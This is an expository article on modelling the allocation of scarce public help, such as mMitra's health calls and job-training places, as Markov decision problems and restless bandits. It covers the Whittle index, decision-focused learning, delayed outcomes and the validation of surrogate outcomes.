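# Allocating scarce help with Markov decision problems and reinforcement learning when outcomes are late or hidden

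## The decision problem and its missing outcome

Many public programmes can serve only some of the people who could use their help, so staff must decide again and again who gets it next. The scarce help may be a training place, a caseworker's time, or a home visit or phone call from a health worker. A Markov decision problem, which is a mathematical model of repeated choices whose effects carry forward in time, can represent these decisions. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good choices in such a model from data. Both need a numerical score of the result after every decision, but the benefit a programme exists to produce often appears only months later, and sometimes nobody records it.

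mMitra is an Indian service that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about their own health and their baby's. About 22% of them drop out within three months, so health workers phone a limited number each week to keep them listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that chooses whom to phone. The programme's database records the length of every automated call, and therefore who listened, but it doesn't record who kept taking iron tablets after the birth. The software therefore chooses whom to phone so as to increase listening, which its designers hope will improve health.

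### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision problem (MDP) divides time into steps, which in the phone programme are weeks. At each step the decision-maker, called the agent, observes a state $s$, a description of the current situation, and takes an action $a$, such as phoning a woman or leaving her alone. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each transition comes with a reward, which is a single number. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

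"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, read this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a second call within two weeks helps a woman little, her state should include whether she was phoned last week. Without that information, the model treats two situations that call for different actions as the same.

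The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards after time $t$, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the sum finite when the process has no fixed end and puts more weight on early rewards. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops after the next step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ amounts to looking about 20 steps ahead and $\gamma = 0.99$ about 100.

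The choice of $\gamma$ matters a lot when benefits come late. With weekly steps, a reward that arrives 26 weeks after a call is worth 78% of its face value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 28% at $\gamma = 0.95$. An analyst who picks 0.95 because the computation converges faster also values a baby's health at six months, perhaps without noticing, about a quarter as much as next week's phone log.

The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

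$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The best achievable action values, written $q_*$, satisfy a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

$$q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value $q_*(s,a)$ is that reward plus the discounted value expected from acting optimally afterward. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest $q_*$ in each state.

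### Bandits, planning and learning

A contextual bandit is a simpler model in which the agent sees a context, acts and collects a reward, and its action does not affect the next context. Murphy's standard example is online advertising, where the context is the page a user is reading and the action is the choice of advertisement. If each action affects only its own reward, this simplification loses nothing, because maximising each reward separately also maximises the total return.

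That condition often fails in allocation. Suppose, as an invented example, that only one call can be made. Calling Asha raises her chance of listening this week by 0.30 and has no later effect. Calling Bina raises hers by 0.20, and four fifths of the gain carries over from each week to the next. A bandit that maximizes this week's listening would choose Asha. In an MDP with $\gamma = 0.95$, the call to Bina is worth $0.20 / (1 - 0.95 \times 0.8)$, or about 0.83 discounted weeks of listening, compared with 0.30 for Asha, so the optimal choice is Bina.

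Today's action can also affect the future through the budget alone. *Dynamically Optimal Treatment Allocation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Adusumilli, Geiecke and Schilter, 2019) studies a planner who meets each person only once, for example when that person becomes unemployed, and must decide then whether to offer training. Training this person leaves less money for a needier one who may arrive tomorrow, so the state includes the remaining budget as well as the person's characteristics. Adusumilli, Geiecke and Schilter point out that bandit algorithms ignore the effect of current actions on future states and eventually learn a static rule.

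If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, and the states and actions are few enough to list, finding the best policy is a matter of computation. Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation without a single new experiment, and this is planning. Reinforcement learning is for the case where the model is unknown. A learner can estimate the model from data and then plan with it, or it can estimate the action values directly, as in Q-learning. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a new target:

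$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The boundary is not strict in practice, since most programmes have old records and can learn from them before changing anything. Adusumilli and colleagues argue for doing this. A standard learner that experiments on live cases has to revisit the same states many times. If the state includes the time left in a budget year, those repeat visits take more years than any programme has.

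A learner that experiments on live cases makes mistakes, and regret measures the resulting loss. Murphy defines regret for an MDP as the gap between the expected return of the best policy and that of the policy in use, summed over the period. This gap is in units of reward, so if the reward counts listening, a learner may have no regret even though people have lost a good deal of health. For a programme, the relevant regret is the welfare lost while learning, compared with the best available policy.

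### Four ways for an outcome to be missing

People say that an outcome is "delayed" or "missing" in several quite different situations, and the remedies differ too.

The outcome may be delayed, meaning that it arrives only after the planner has made further decisions. In the job-training data that Adusumilli and colleagues use, the outcome is known three years after treatment, so a planner who fills places weekly would go through about 150 more rounds before seeing the first result. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) gives an early formal model, in which feedback on the decision at time $t$ arrives at $t + \tau_t$. Because the lag $\tau_t$ varies, feedback on a recent decision can arrive before feedback on an older one. Several results may also arrive at once, as *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (2023) notes.

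Delays of less than a year can also cause problems. The recommender system in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) computes its main reward from 60 days of a user's engagement, though partial signals arrive earlier. Liotet argues in the thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that collecting rewards late usually slows learning without changing how well the learner eventually performs. That seems right for a system that runs indefinitely, but if a training scheme has two years of funding and a three-year outcome, its funding will end before the first outcomes are known.

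Alternatively, the action may take effect late. A jobseeker assigned to a caseworker today may wait weeks in a queue for the first meeting, and the wait itself can reduce the benefit. Faster record-keeping would not help, since there is nothing to record during those weeks, so the model has to account for the delay. Liotet describes the usual solution, which is to augment the state. For this kind of delay, the augmented state is the present state plus the list of actions chosen but still pending, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again.

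The literature sometimes treats these lags as one. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), for example, distinguishes lags in seeing the state, computing the decision and carrying it out, then works with their total because only the total matters for choosing actions. But that result concerns states. Liotet treats the late collection of rewards separately because the difficulty there is crediting each reward to the right decision. The difference matters when reading early results. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (2022) observes that clinical trials have both lags at once, because medical feedback takes time to obtain and patients do not respond to treatment immediately. A flat reading at week four might mean that the data are not in yet, that the drug has not started to work, or that it never will.

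("Delayed reward" has one more sense, which has nothing to do with records. In chess the designer gives no reward until the game ends, because scoring single moves is hard. Liotet calls this sparse reward.)

Some outcomes are recorded only if somebody pays to measure them. In mMitra, one such outcome is health behaviour after birth, which Verma and colleagues measured through a telephone survey three months after the expected delivery date. Of the 34,453 women in the study's cohorts, callers tried 3,024 and completed 1,554 interviews. Money is only part of the problem, because the people who drop out of such a survey are not a random sample. The reasons for missing interviews included loss of the pregnancy, which is directly related to maternal health. Deciding whom to survey and when is therefore a second allocation problem.

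Finally, the outcome may never be recorded. Adusumilli and colleagues give the example of a home-visiting programme with a fixed number of caseworkers, which has to turn families away when it is full. If the programme loses contact with those families, it will not find out how they fared, and later spending cannot recover the missing data on their first year. Even perfect follow-up leaves a gap, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same person under the other action. Statisticians can only estimate this for groups, by comparing people who got the service with similar people who did not.

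Unobserved outcomes include those that someone must pay to measure and those that nobody will ever record. An outcome can move from the first group to the second over time. For example, someone could have measured the outcome of a woman outside the mMitra survey three months after she gave birth, but not a year later.

### What the algorithm maximises

The Bellman equation includes a reward $r(s,a)$ at every step, so the designer must specify one. In many problems most rewards are zero, but if all of them are zero, every action has the same value and every policy is optimal. Setting the reward to zero because the outcome is unknown has the same effect as saying that nothing of value happened. In theory, a designer could put a single large reward at the end, when the health outcome is due. In a real programme, somebody must observe or predict that reward before a learner can use it, so designers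 use something that the records already contain each week.

The welfare outcome is the benefit that the programme exists to produce, such as health or stable employment. The proxy reward is the quantity that the algorithm maximises instead. Verma and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each week in which a woman listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. They call listening a "strong proxy" and the change in health behaviour the "ultimate metric". Even that metric is a stand-in for health, since it measures behaviours, such as taking calcium tablets, that should improve health.

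The true reward is the reward that would express the welfare outcome exactly, if anyone could write it down and observe it. It differs from the welfare outcome because turning a fact about someone's life into a number attached to a state and an action takes a good deal of judgement. For example, Adusumilli and colleagues define welfare as the discounted sum over people of the difference between each person's outcome under the chosen action and without treatment. That formula weighs everyone's gain equally, except that gains to later arrivals count for less. Another planner might agree on every fact and still reject either choice. Some goals also can't be expressed as a standard reward, which depends only on the current step. Murphy notes that a reward may have to depend on a stretch of history. "Six months in steady work" is such a goal, unless the designer includes the length of employment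 in the state.

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning and never for capturing pieces, since a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. This advice is easy to follow in chess, where the result of every game is known, but the phone programme cannot follow it because it has no record of most of its outcomes.

The question, then, is when a policy that maximises the proxy also raises the welfare outcome. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy under the two rewards, and $\pi_0$ for the base policy, the existing or reference way of allocating. The designer computes

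$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$$

and hopes that $J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)$.

This condition does not require a perfect proxy. In a process without a fixed end, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state, which does not change the ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change it either. The dangerous errors are those that vary by person or action. Suppose a week of listening is worth one unit of health to Asha, who has no other source of advice, and 0.2 units to Bina, whose sister is a nurse. Calling Bina still adds more listening than calling Asha, 0.83 weeks against 0.30, but it adds only about 0.17 units of health against Asha's 0.30. The planner solves its problem correctly by calling Bina, even though calling Asha would improve health more, and the listening records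 would not reveal the mistake.

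## Writing the allocation as a Markov decision problem

Before any learning starts, a designer chooses the unit, the state, the actions, the reward, the time step, the capacity limit and the horizon. Each choice moves some people up the list for help and others down it, usually without any debate about who should come first.

The phone programme illustrates them well because Verma and colleagues have published its model in detail. ARMMAN, the Indian non-profit that runs mMitra, began using a system called SAHELI, which is based on this model, in April 2022 to draw up its weekly call lists.

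### The choices in order

The **unit** is one enrolled woman. Each woman has her own small MDP, independent of the others, so in the model a call to one woman has no effect on her neighbour. If women pass on what they hear, the model undervalues calls to those with many friends in the programme.

**State.** In any week a woman is either engaged ($s=1$) or not engaged ($s=0$) by the 30-second rule described earlier, so a woman who always hangs up after 25 seconds counts the same as one who never answers. The average message lasts one minute according to Verma and colleagues, and 115 seconds according to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022), so the threshold is between a quarter and a half of an average message.

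Two states also leave out how long she has gone without listening. Someone who missed one week after five months of listening is in the same state as someone who has not listened since she enrolled, although a call will probably affect them differently. This seems to matter in practice, since *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) reports significant deviations from the Markov assumption in ARMMAN's data. Adding the history to the state would help, but four weeks of history makes 16 states instead of two. Each state needs its own transition probabilities, with and without a call, and no woman's record has nearly enough data to estimate them all.

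In *Learn to Intervene*, Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) used three states for the same programme, which they named self-motivated, persuadable and lost cause. They stopped at three because learning from live cases slows as the number of states grows. The third state separates women whom a call might influence from women whom it probably won't. It also keeps a "lost cause" near the bottom of the list for as long as she is in that state, however badly she needs the information. Where the state describes a patient's health, *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) argues for more than two states because two cannot capture levels of severity. If mild and severe illness share a state, a reward defined on that state cannot put the severe cases first.

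**Action.** Each week the programme either phones a woman or does not. A call uses capacity only in the week it is made, as in all standard restless bandits (the class of model that SAHELI uses, explained below). *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) contrasts this with longer treatments, where accepting a patient today leaves less room for others later. ARMMAN also did not want to phone the same woman too often. Mate, Madaan and colleagues, who built the version that ARMMAN first tried in the field, therefore added "sleeping states" (*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). A woman enters these states after a call, and they keep her off the list for a fixed number of weeks.

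**Time step.** SAHELI works in weeks because ARMMAN plans its calls by the week. Biswas and colleagues count 140 automated calls over 80 weeks, or fewer than two a week, so a woman who misses one because she is travelling can look disengaged. With a monthly step, one missed call would matter less, but a woman who had stopped listening would wait longer for her call.

**Capacity limit.** At most $K$ women can get a call in any week:

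$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,t} \le K$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if woman $i$ gets a call in week $t$ and 0 otherwise. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the weekly limit $K$ is 18 calls for a group of 639 women, or under 3% of them. The limit applies to calls, not hours, so a woman who takes five attempts to reach uses as much of it as one who picks up at once. Unused calls do not carry over to the next week.

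**Horizon.** Verma and colleagues add up discounted rewards with no end date, whereas Biswas and colleagues maximise the average reward over a fixed number of steps. Enrolment ends about a year after the birth, but the two-state model doesn't record how many weeks a woman has left. A call in her last month therefore gets the same score as one in her first, even though it has far less time to help.

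The **reward** is the state itself, $R(s)=s$. Every engaged week counts the same for every woman, whether or not she already knew the information in the message. A call's only value is the engaged weeks it adds.

### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

With these choices made, the problem is a restless bandit, meaning many small MDPs that all keep changing while the planner can act on only a few of them. Researchers call each small MDP an arm, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Niño-Mora (2023) recounts the history in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. In the classic bandit problem, an arm changes state only when someone plays it. Gittins and Jones proved that the planner can then compute a score for each arm separately and, under discounting, do as well as any policy could by always playing the arm with the highest score. In 1988, Whittle extended the problem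 to arms that change state even when nobody plays them. The phone programme needs Whittle's version because a woman may start or stop listening even if nobody phones her.

The drawback is that the problem becomes too large to solve exactly. The planner's full state is the list of every woman's state, and 639 women with two states each have $2^{639}$ joint states, a number with 193 digits. The Bellman equation must hold in every joint state, and each one allows more than $10^{34}$ ways to pick 18 women. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Niño-Mora notes that this holds even when every transition is certain.

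Whittle's way round was to relax the capacity limit. Suppose that the planner has to make $K$ calls a week only on average, and may make more in one week and fewer in another. A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, turns this average limit into a price $\lambda$, which enters as a payment for every woman left alone. The women then have nothing to do with one another except that they all face the same price, and the huge problem splits into $N$ tiny ones. In each, the value of an action is

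$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[a=0] + R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\lambda(s'), \qquad V_\lambda(s) = \max_a Q_\lambda(s,a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=0]$ is 1 if the planner leaves the woman alone and 0 if she gets a call. Nobody really pays $\lambda$. It serves to measure how much a call is worth, through the Whittle index:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,0) = Q_\lambda(s,1)\}$$

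A woman's Whittle index is the smallest extra reward for inaction that makes leaving her alone as good as calling her. If a call would help her a lot, that reward has to be large. Every week the software looks up each woman's index for her present state and puts the $K$ women with the highest indices on the call list, which restores the strict weekly limit. A binary search finds each index by guessing a reward, solving the woman's small MDP, and adjusting the guess. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) points out that the work grows only in proportion to the number of women, because no woman's index depends on anyone else's.

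The method requires indexability, which means that if it is best to leave someone alone in a given state, it must remain best as $\lambda$ rises. Otherwise a woman could be worth calling at a high $\lambda$ but not at a lower one, and a single score would not describe her. Niño-Mora reports that many applications assume, without proof, the structure they need to establish indexability.

Even when the condition holds, ranking by the index is a heuristic. Whittle conjectured that its average reward per arm approaches the optimum as the population grows with $K/N$ held fixed. Later work has proved versions of this under further conditions, which is reassuring for a programme with thousands of members.

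### Two people and one call

An invented example shows what the index favours. Suppose calls help only disengaged people. Let $p$ be the probability that an engaged person stays engaged next week, $q_0$ the probability that a disengaged person returns without a call, and $q_1$ the probability that she returns after a call.

For a disengaged person, the two actions are equally good when

$$\lambda + \gamma\left[q_0 V(1) + (1-q_0)V(0)\right] = \gamma\left[q_1 V(1) + (1-q_1)V(0)\right]$$

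which rearranges to $\lambda = \gamma (q_1-q_0)\,[V(1)-V(0)]$. The remaining unknown is $V(1)-V(0)$, the value of being engaged rather than not. Calls do nothing for engaged people, so with any positive payment it is best to leave them alone, and $V(1) = \lambda + 1 + \gamma[pV(1) + (1-p)V(0)]$. For the disengaged person both actions are equally good at this $\lambda$, so the value of leaving her alone will do: $V(0) = \lambda + \gamma[q_0V(1) + (1-q_0)V(0)]$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

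$$V(1)-V(0) = 1 + \gamma(p-q_0)\,[V(1)-V(0)] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(p-q_0)}$$

and therefore

$$W(0) = \frac{\gamma\,(q_1-q_0)}{1-\gamma\,(p-q_0)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, two people compare as follows.

| | Stays engaged ($p$) | Returns unaided ($q_0$) | Returns after a call ($q_1$) | Gain from the call | Value of being engaged | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.70 | 0.73 |
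| Person B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

A call has a larger immediate effect on B, so a planner who cared only about next week, or who used a discount factor below about 0.45, would phone B. But B disengages after half of her engaged weeks and often returns without help. A's engagement lasts, and she rarely regains it without help, so calling her adds more engaged weeks in total. An engaged person of either kind has an index of zero because a call would not affect her.

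If A and B were the only women in the programme, B would do fairly well, because she would get the call whenever she was disengaged and A was engaged. But a larger programme might have 639 women, about half like A and half like B, and 18 calls a week. Even if every call goes to someone like A, nearly 200 women like A are disengaged in a typical week, so no calls are ever left for women like B, although 70% of them would be listening a week after getting one.

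Published simulations show the same pattern. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that almost half of the arms were never selected under the Whittle policy. It also warns that a person who gets no calls can drift into a bad state where even a call achieves little, so her score stays low. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) gives much the same explanation for the concentration as the example does. The index favours people whom a call helps to stay in the good state, even if they are the same people every time. The paper connects this with a utilitarian view of justice, on which only the total matters, and notes that it may conflict with treating people equally or putting the worst-off first.

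Herlihy and colleagues found that the method fails if everyone is promised at least one call within a set number of weeks. The planner can no longer score each woman separately, because whether her promised call fits on this week's list depends on how many others are due one. Calling everyone in turn is simple and equal but greatly reduces the total reward. Their policy instead guarantees each person a minimum probability of a call at every step and maximises the reward within that limit. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, which cannot exceed $K/N$, or under 3% a week for the group of 639 women.

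As with Asha and Bina, this ranking is by listening, and a ranking by health could reverse it.

### Learning the transition probabilities

The probabilities were given in the example, but nobody knows them for a real woman, especially on the day she enrols. There are four to estimate, one for each combination of her current state and whether she gets a call.

Mate and colleagues had records of 4,238 women who enrolled between May and July 2020. Calls were so scarce that there was little evidence of how any one woman responded to them, so the team pooled women into groups. Of the four grouping methods they tried, they chose one that clusters women by how their listening changed from week to week without calls. It then trains a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to assign a newcomer to one of 40 clusters using registration details such as her age, education,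 income bracket, number of children and who in the family owns the phone. Everyone in a cluster shares the same probabilities, so the whole programme needs only 80 index values, two per cluster. A newcomer's priority for a call depends on her current state and on how women with similar registration details behaved in 2020.

The chosen method had an average error of 0.027, against about 0.22 for the others. Some of that advantage probably arises because the method groups women by their behaviour without calls, which is also what the team had enough data to check. The index depends just as much on the gain from a call. A few clusters had no usable data on calls, so the team used a rule of thumb for them. Errors in estimating this gain can reorder the list. For example, B moves ahead of A if the estimate of A's chance of returning after a call falls from 0.4 to below 0.28.

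Verma and colleagues describe a later version in which a neural network $f_w$, with adjustable weights $w$, takes a woman's registration features $x$ and outputs her four probabilities. They call the plain way of training it two-stage learning. In the first stage, the network learns to predict the recorded transitions as well as possible, by minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$L(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log P_w(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

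In the second stage, the software computes Whittle indices from the predictions and makes the list.

This loss gives every recorded transition the same weight. With 18 calls a week among 639 women, about 97% of the transitions come from weeks without a call. A network can predict those very well and still estimate poorly how much calls help. A better prediction also lowers the loss as much for a woman who will never be near the top 18 as for one on the boundary.

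Decision-focused learning trains the same network on the quality of the list. For each setting of the weights, the training program predicts the probabilities, computes the indices, turns them into a calling policy, and estimates from old records how much listening that policy would have produced. This last step is off-policy evaluation, or OPE. The program then moves the weights in the direction that raises the estimate, which it finds with the chain rule:

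$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{OPE}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\mathrm{OPE}}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{dw}$$

The last factor, $dP/dw$, is the usual derivative of a neural network's output with respect to its weights. The factor $dW/dP$ is how far an index moves when a probability changes. In the example, raising the chance of return after a call by 0.01 adds 0.024 to A's index and 0.011 to B's, so an error in A's probability distorts the index more than the same error in B's. For larger models, Wang and colleagues show that the index is the solution of a small system of linear equations, which a computer can differentiate.

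The factor $d\pi/dW$ was harder to handle because a strict top-18 list changes only when a woman on the list swaps places with one off it. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. During training, Wang and colleagues replace the strict list with a soft version, in which each woman's probability of getting a call rises smoothly with her index. The first factor, $d\,\mathrm{OPE}/d\pi$, is the change in estimated listening as those probabilities change. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of women, while the earlier decision-focused methods they compared it with failed at 30 women.

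Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of training on records from ARMMAN's programme, without making any new calls. Over seven weeks and 126 calls, women listened to about 15 more messages under the two-stage method than with no calls, about the same gain as from choosing women at random. Decision-focused learning gained about 50 messages, although its predictions of individual transitions were slightly worse. These are estimates, so the later field trials are a better guide to the size of the effect.

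The two methods also chose different women. Of those selected by the two-stage method, 13% had already given birth, compared with 2.8% under decision-focused learning. Changing the loss function therefore meant that fewer calls went to new mothers. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in income between the two groups.

"Decision-focused" here means trained for decisions that raise $R(s)=s$. Because the network's predictions are fitted to that reward, ARMMAN would have to retrain it if the reward changed. ARMMAN could reuse a two-stage model with a different reward, since that model is trained to predict how women behave.

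Biswas and colleagues run Q-learning separately for each woman, which avoids estimating probabilities, and rank women by the difference between the estimated values of calling and not calling. Their method picks women at random fairly often at first and less often later. They prove that it converges, but the proof requires visiting every state and action infinitely often. Mate and colleagues object that such methods either treat all arms as identical or need thousands of observations per arm. Each arm here is a woman who may drop out within weeks of enrolling, too soon to provide that many observations.

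### When people arrive once and the budget runs down

SAHELI's model suits a programme whose members stay for months. For job training, where the planner meets each person only once, Adusumilli and colleagues use a single MDP for the planner instead of one for each person. The state is $(x, z, t)$, where $x$ describes the person who has just arrived, $z$ is the remaining budget and $t$ is the date. Treating someone reduces the budget by a cost $c$. The person then leaves the model, which accounts for her later outcomes only through the reward $r(x)$, the expected gain from treating someone like her.

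Let $h(z,t)$ be the most welfare that the planner can expect from a budget $z$ at date $t$. Leaving aside the slight discounting between one arrival and the next, their equations imply that the planner should treat the person if

$$r(x) > h(z,t) - h(z-c,t)$$

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the place for someone else. It works like $\lambda$ in Whittle's relaxation, except that it changes as the money and the year run out. Suppose that one more person will arrive after this one, and that training is equally likely to raise that person's earnings by \$1,000 or \$3,000. With one place left, keeping it is worth \$2,000 on average, so the planner should turn away someone today who would gain \$1,000. With two places left, the planner should accept the same person, because there will still be a place for the next one.

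Adusumilli and colleagues apply the method to data on 9,223 people from a randomised trial of job training in the United States, under the Job Training Partnership Act. Their simulated planner has one year and enough money to train a quarter of the 5,309 people expected to arrive, and decides whom to train based on age, education, previous earnings, budget and date. The learned policy produced about 25% more welfare than a fixed rule from earlier work. The terms for budget and date contributed very little to that gain, less than the theory might suggest. Most of it probably came from fitting the rule to the people who arrive over the simulated year, which the fixed rule did not take into account.

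The arrival model is well suited to late outcomes because nothing that happens to a person after the decision affects the planner's next state. Its reward can therefore be an effect on earnings over 30 months, estimated from an old trial. The planner does not have to wait for this year's results or substitute a measure that is recorded every week. However, the old estimates must hold for this year's jobseekers, and earnings are only part of how a job affects someone.

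It is also harsher, because a jobseeker whom the planner turns away gets no second chance, whereas a woman whom SAHELI passes over this week is still in the programme next week. Two people of the same age, education and earnings can get different answers in March and November because of what the planner spent in between. The model assumes that the policy does not change who arrives or when. If jobseekers learn that places are easier to get at certain times of year, those who are able to wait will come then. Adusumilli and colleagues suggest that a planner worried about this can consider only policies that change slowly over the year.

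## Choosing a proxy and testing whether it can stand in for the outcome

The training planner could take its reward from an old trial, but the phone programme relies on listening as its proxy. Whether listening is a good proxy depends on how calls, listening and health affect one another. Medical statisticians worked out most of the conditions for a good proxy, because the outcomes they study, such as death from cancer, can take years to appear. Their trials often use an earlier measurement, such as tumour size, as a surrogate.

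### Prentice's criterion

Papers in the 1980s mainly required a surrogate to have a plausible biological link to the outcome and to correlate well with it. Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, under which a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome.

He then turned this into a condition on data. Let $A$ be the action (1 for a call, 0 for none), $M$ the early measurement and $Y$ the welfare outcome. The condition is

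$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid M$$

which means that once $M$ is known, $A$ carries no further information about $Y$. (Prentice wrote it for death rates over time, with $M$ as the surrogate's whole history so far.) The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome. In the phone programme, take women with identical listening records, some of whom got calls. The criterion requires the called and uncalled women to have the same expected health. If health workers also answer questions about bleeding during their calls, the called women may do better, and listening fails the criterion.

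A surrogate can correlate with the outcome without affecting it, so correlation is not enough to justify using it. Women with more free time or schooling may both listen more and have healthier babies. If the messages taught them nothing, listening would still predict health, but calls that got women to listen more would not improve it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, describes the same problem at online companies. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to stay with it for months.

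A surrogate can also mislead when the treatment has effects that bypass it. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* describes a trial of drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats but led to more deaths.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard it is to define a surrogate that passes. Suppose a screening trial counts diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The category must be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death after such a diagnosis. The 30-second rule for listening could fail the second requirement. If a call persuades women to stay on the line for 35 seconds while other engaged women hear the whole message, both groups count as equally engaged but have learned different amounts.

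Under Prentice's criterion, a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. He thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. His definition also concerns only whether a treatment has an effect, whereas a planner choosing 18 women out of 639 needs to know how large the effect would be for each woman. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the conditions are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no endpoints.

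### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, the effect predicted from the surrogate has the opposite sign to the actual effect on the outcome. This can happen even if calls affect health only through listening. In an invented example, a call gets 60% of women to start listening, which lowers their outcome by 1 because it displaces a clinic visit. A call has no effect on the other 40%, although listening would raise their outcome by 3.

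| Share of women | Effect of a call on listening | Effect of listening on the outcome | Effect of a call on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Calls do harm even though they raise listening on average and listening helps on average. Multiplying these two average effects gives an expected gain of 0.36, which is wrong because the average effect of listening includes the 40% whose listening the calls never change.

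Ordinary records could make calls look even better. Suppose that the 40% already listen, which is why calls don't change their behaviour, and that anyone who does not listen has an outcome of 0. Before the calls begin, listeners have an average outcome of 3. Calls raise the share who listen from 40% to 100%, so the gain estimated from the records is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, although the true change is still −0.6.

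Prentice's criterion detects the problem here. Among listeners, the average outcome is 3 without calls and 0.6 with them, so knowing whether a woman was called still helps predict her outcome once we know that she listens. But an analyst can check this only with a study that recorded calls, listening and outcomes for the same women.

### The surrogate index

Many programmes have no such study. They may have a recent trial whose outcomes have not been recorded yet, and older records that contain outcomes but not the new treatment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine the two. Here $X$ stands for characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age and education.

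| | Action $A$ | Early measurements $M$ | Characteristics $X$ | Outcome $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | recorded | recorded | recorded | missing |
| Older records | missing | recorded | recorded | recorded |

The analyst first uses the older records to predict the outcome from the early measurements and characteristics:

$$\mu(m,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\left[Y \mid M=m, X=x\right]$$

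This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then computes it for everyone in the trial and compares the treated with the untreated. If the trial assigned treatment at random, the estimated effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}\left[\mu(M,X)\mid A=1\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}\left[\mu(M,X)\mid A=0\right]$$

If the prediction is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight and adding the results. Using several measurements makes the method more credible. A school programme may raise later wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics score alone would miss part of the effect.

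Besides fair assignment in the trial, the method needs two assumptions. The first, **surrogacy**, requires Prentice's criterion to hold among people with the same characteristics. If it does not hold, the index misses any part of the effect that does not pass through the proxies. For example, smaller classes may raise earnings through skills that tests do not capture, and an index built from test scores would leave out that part of the gain.

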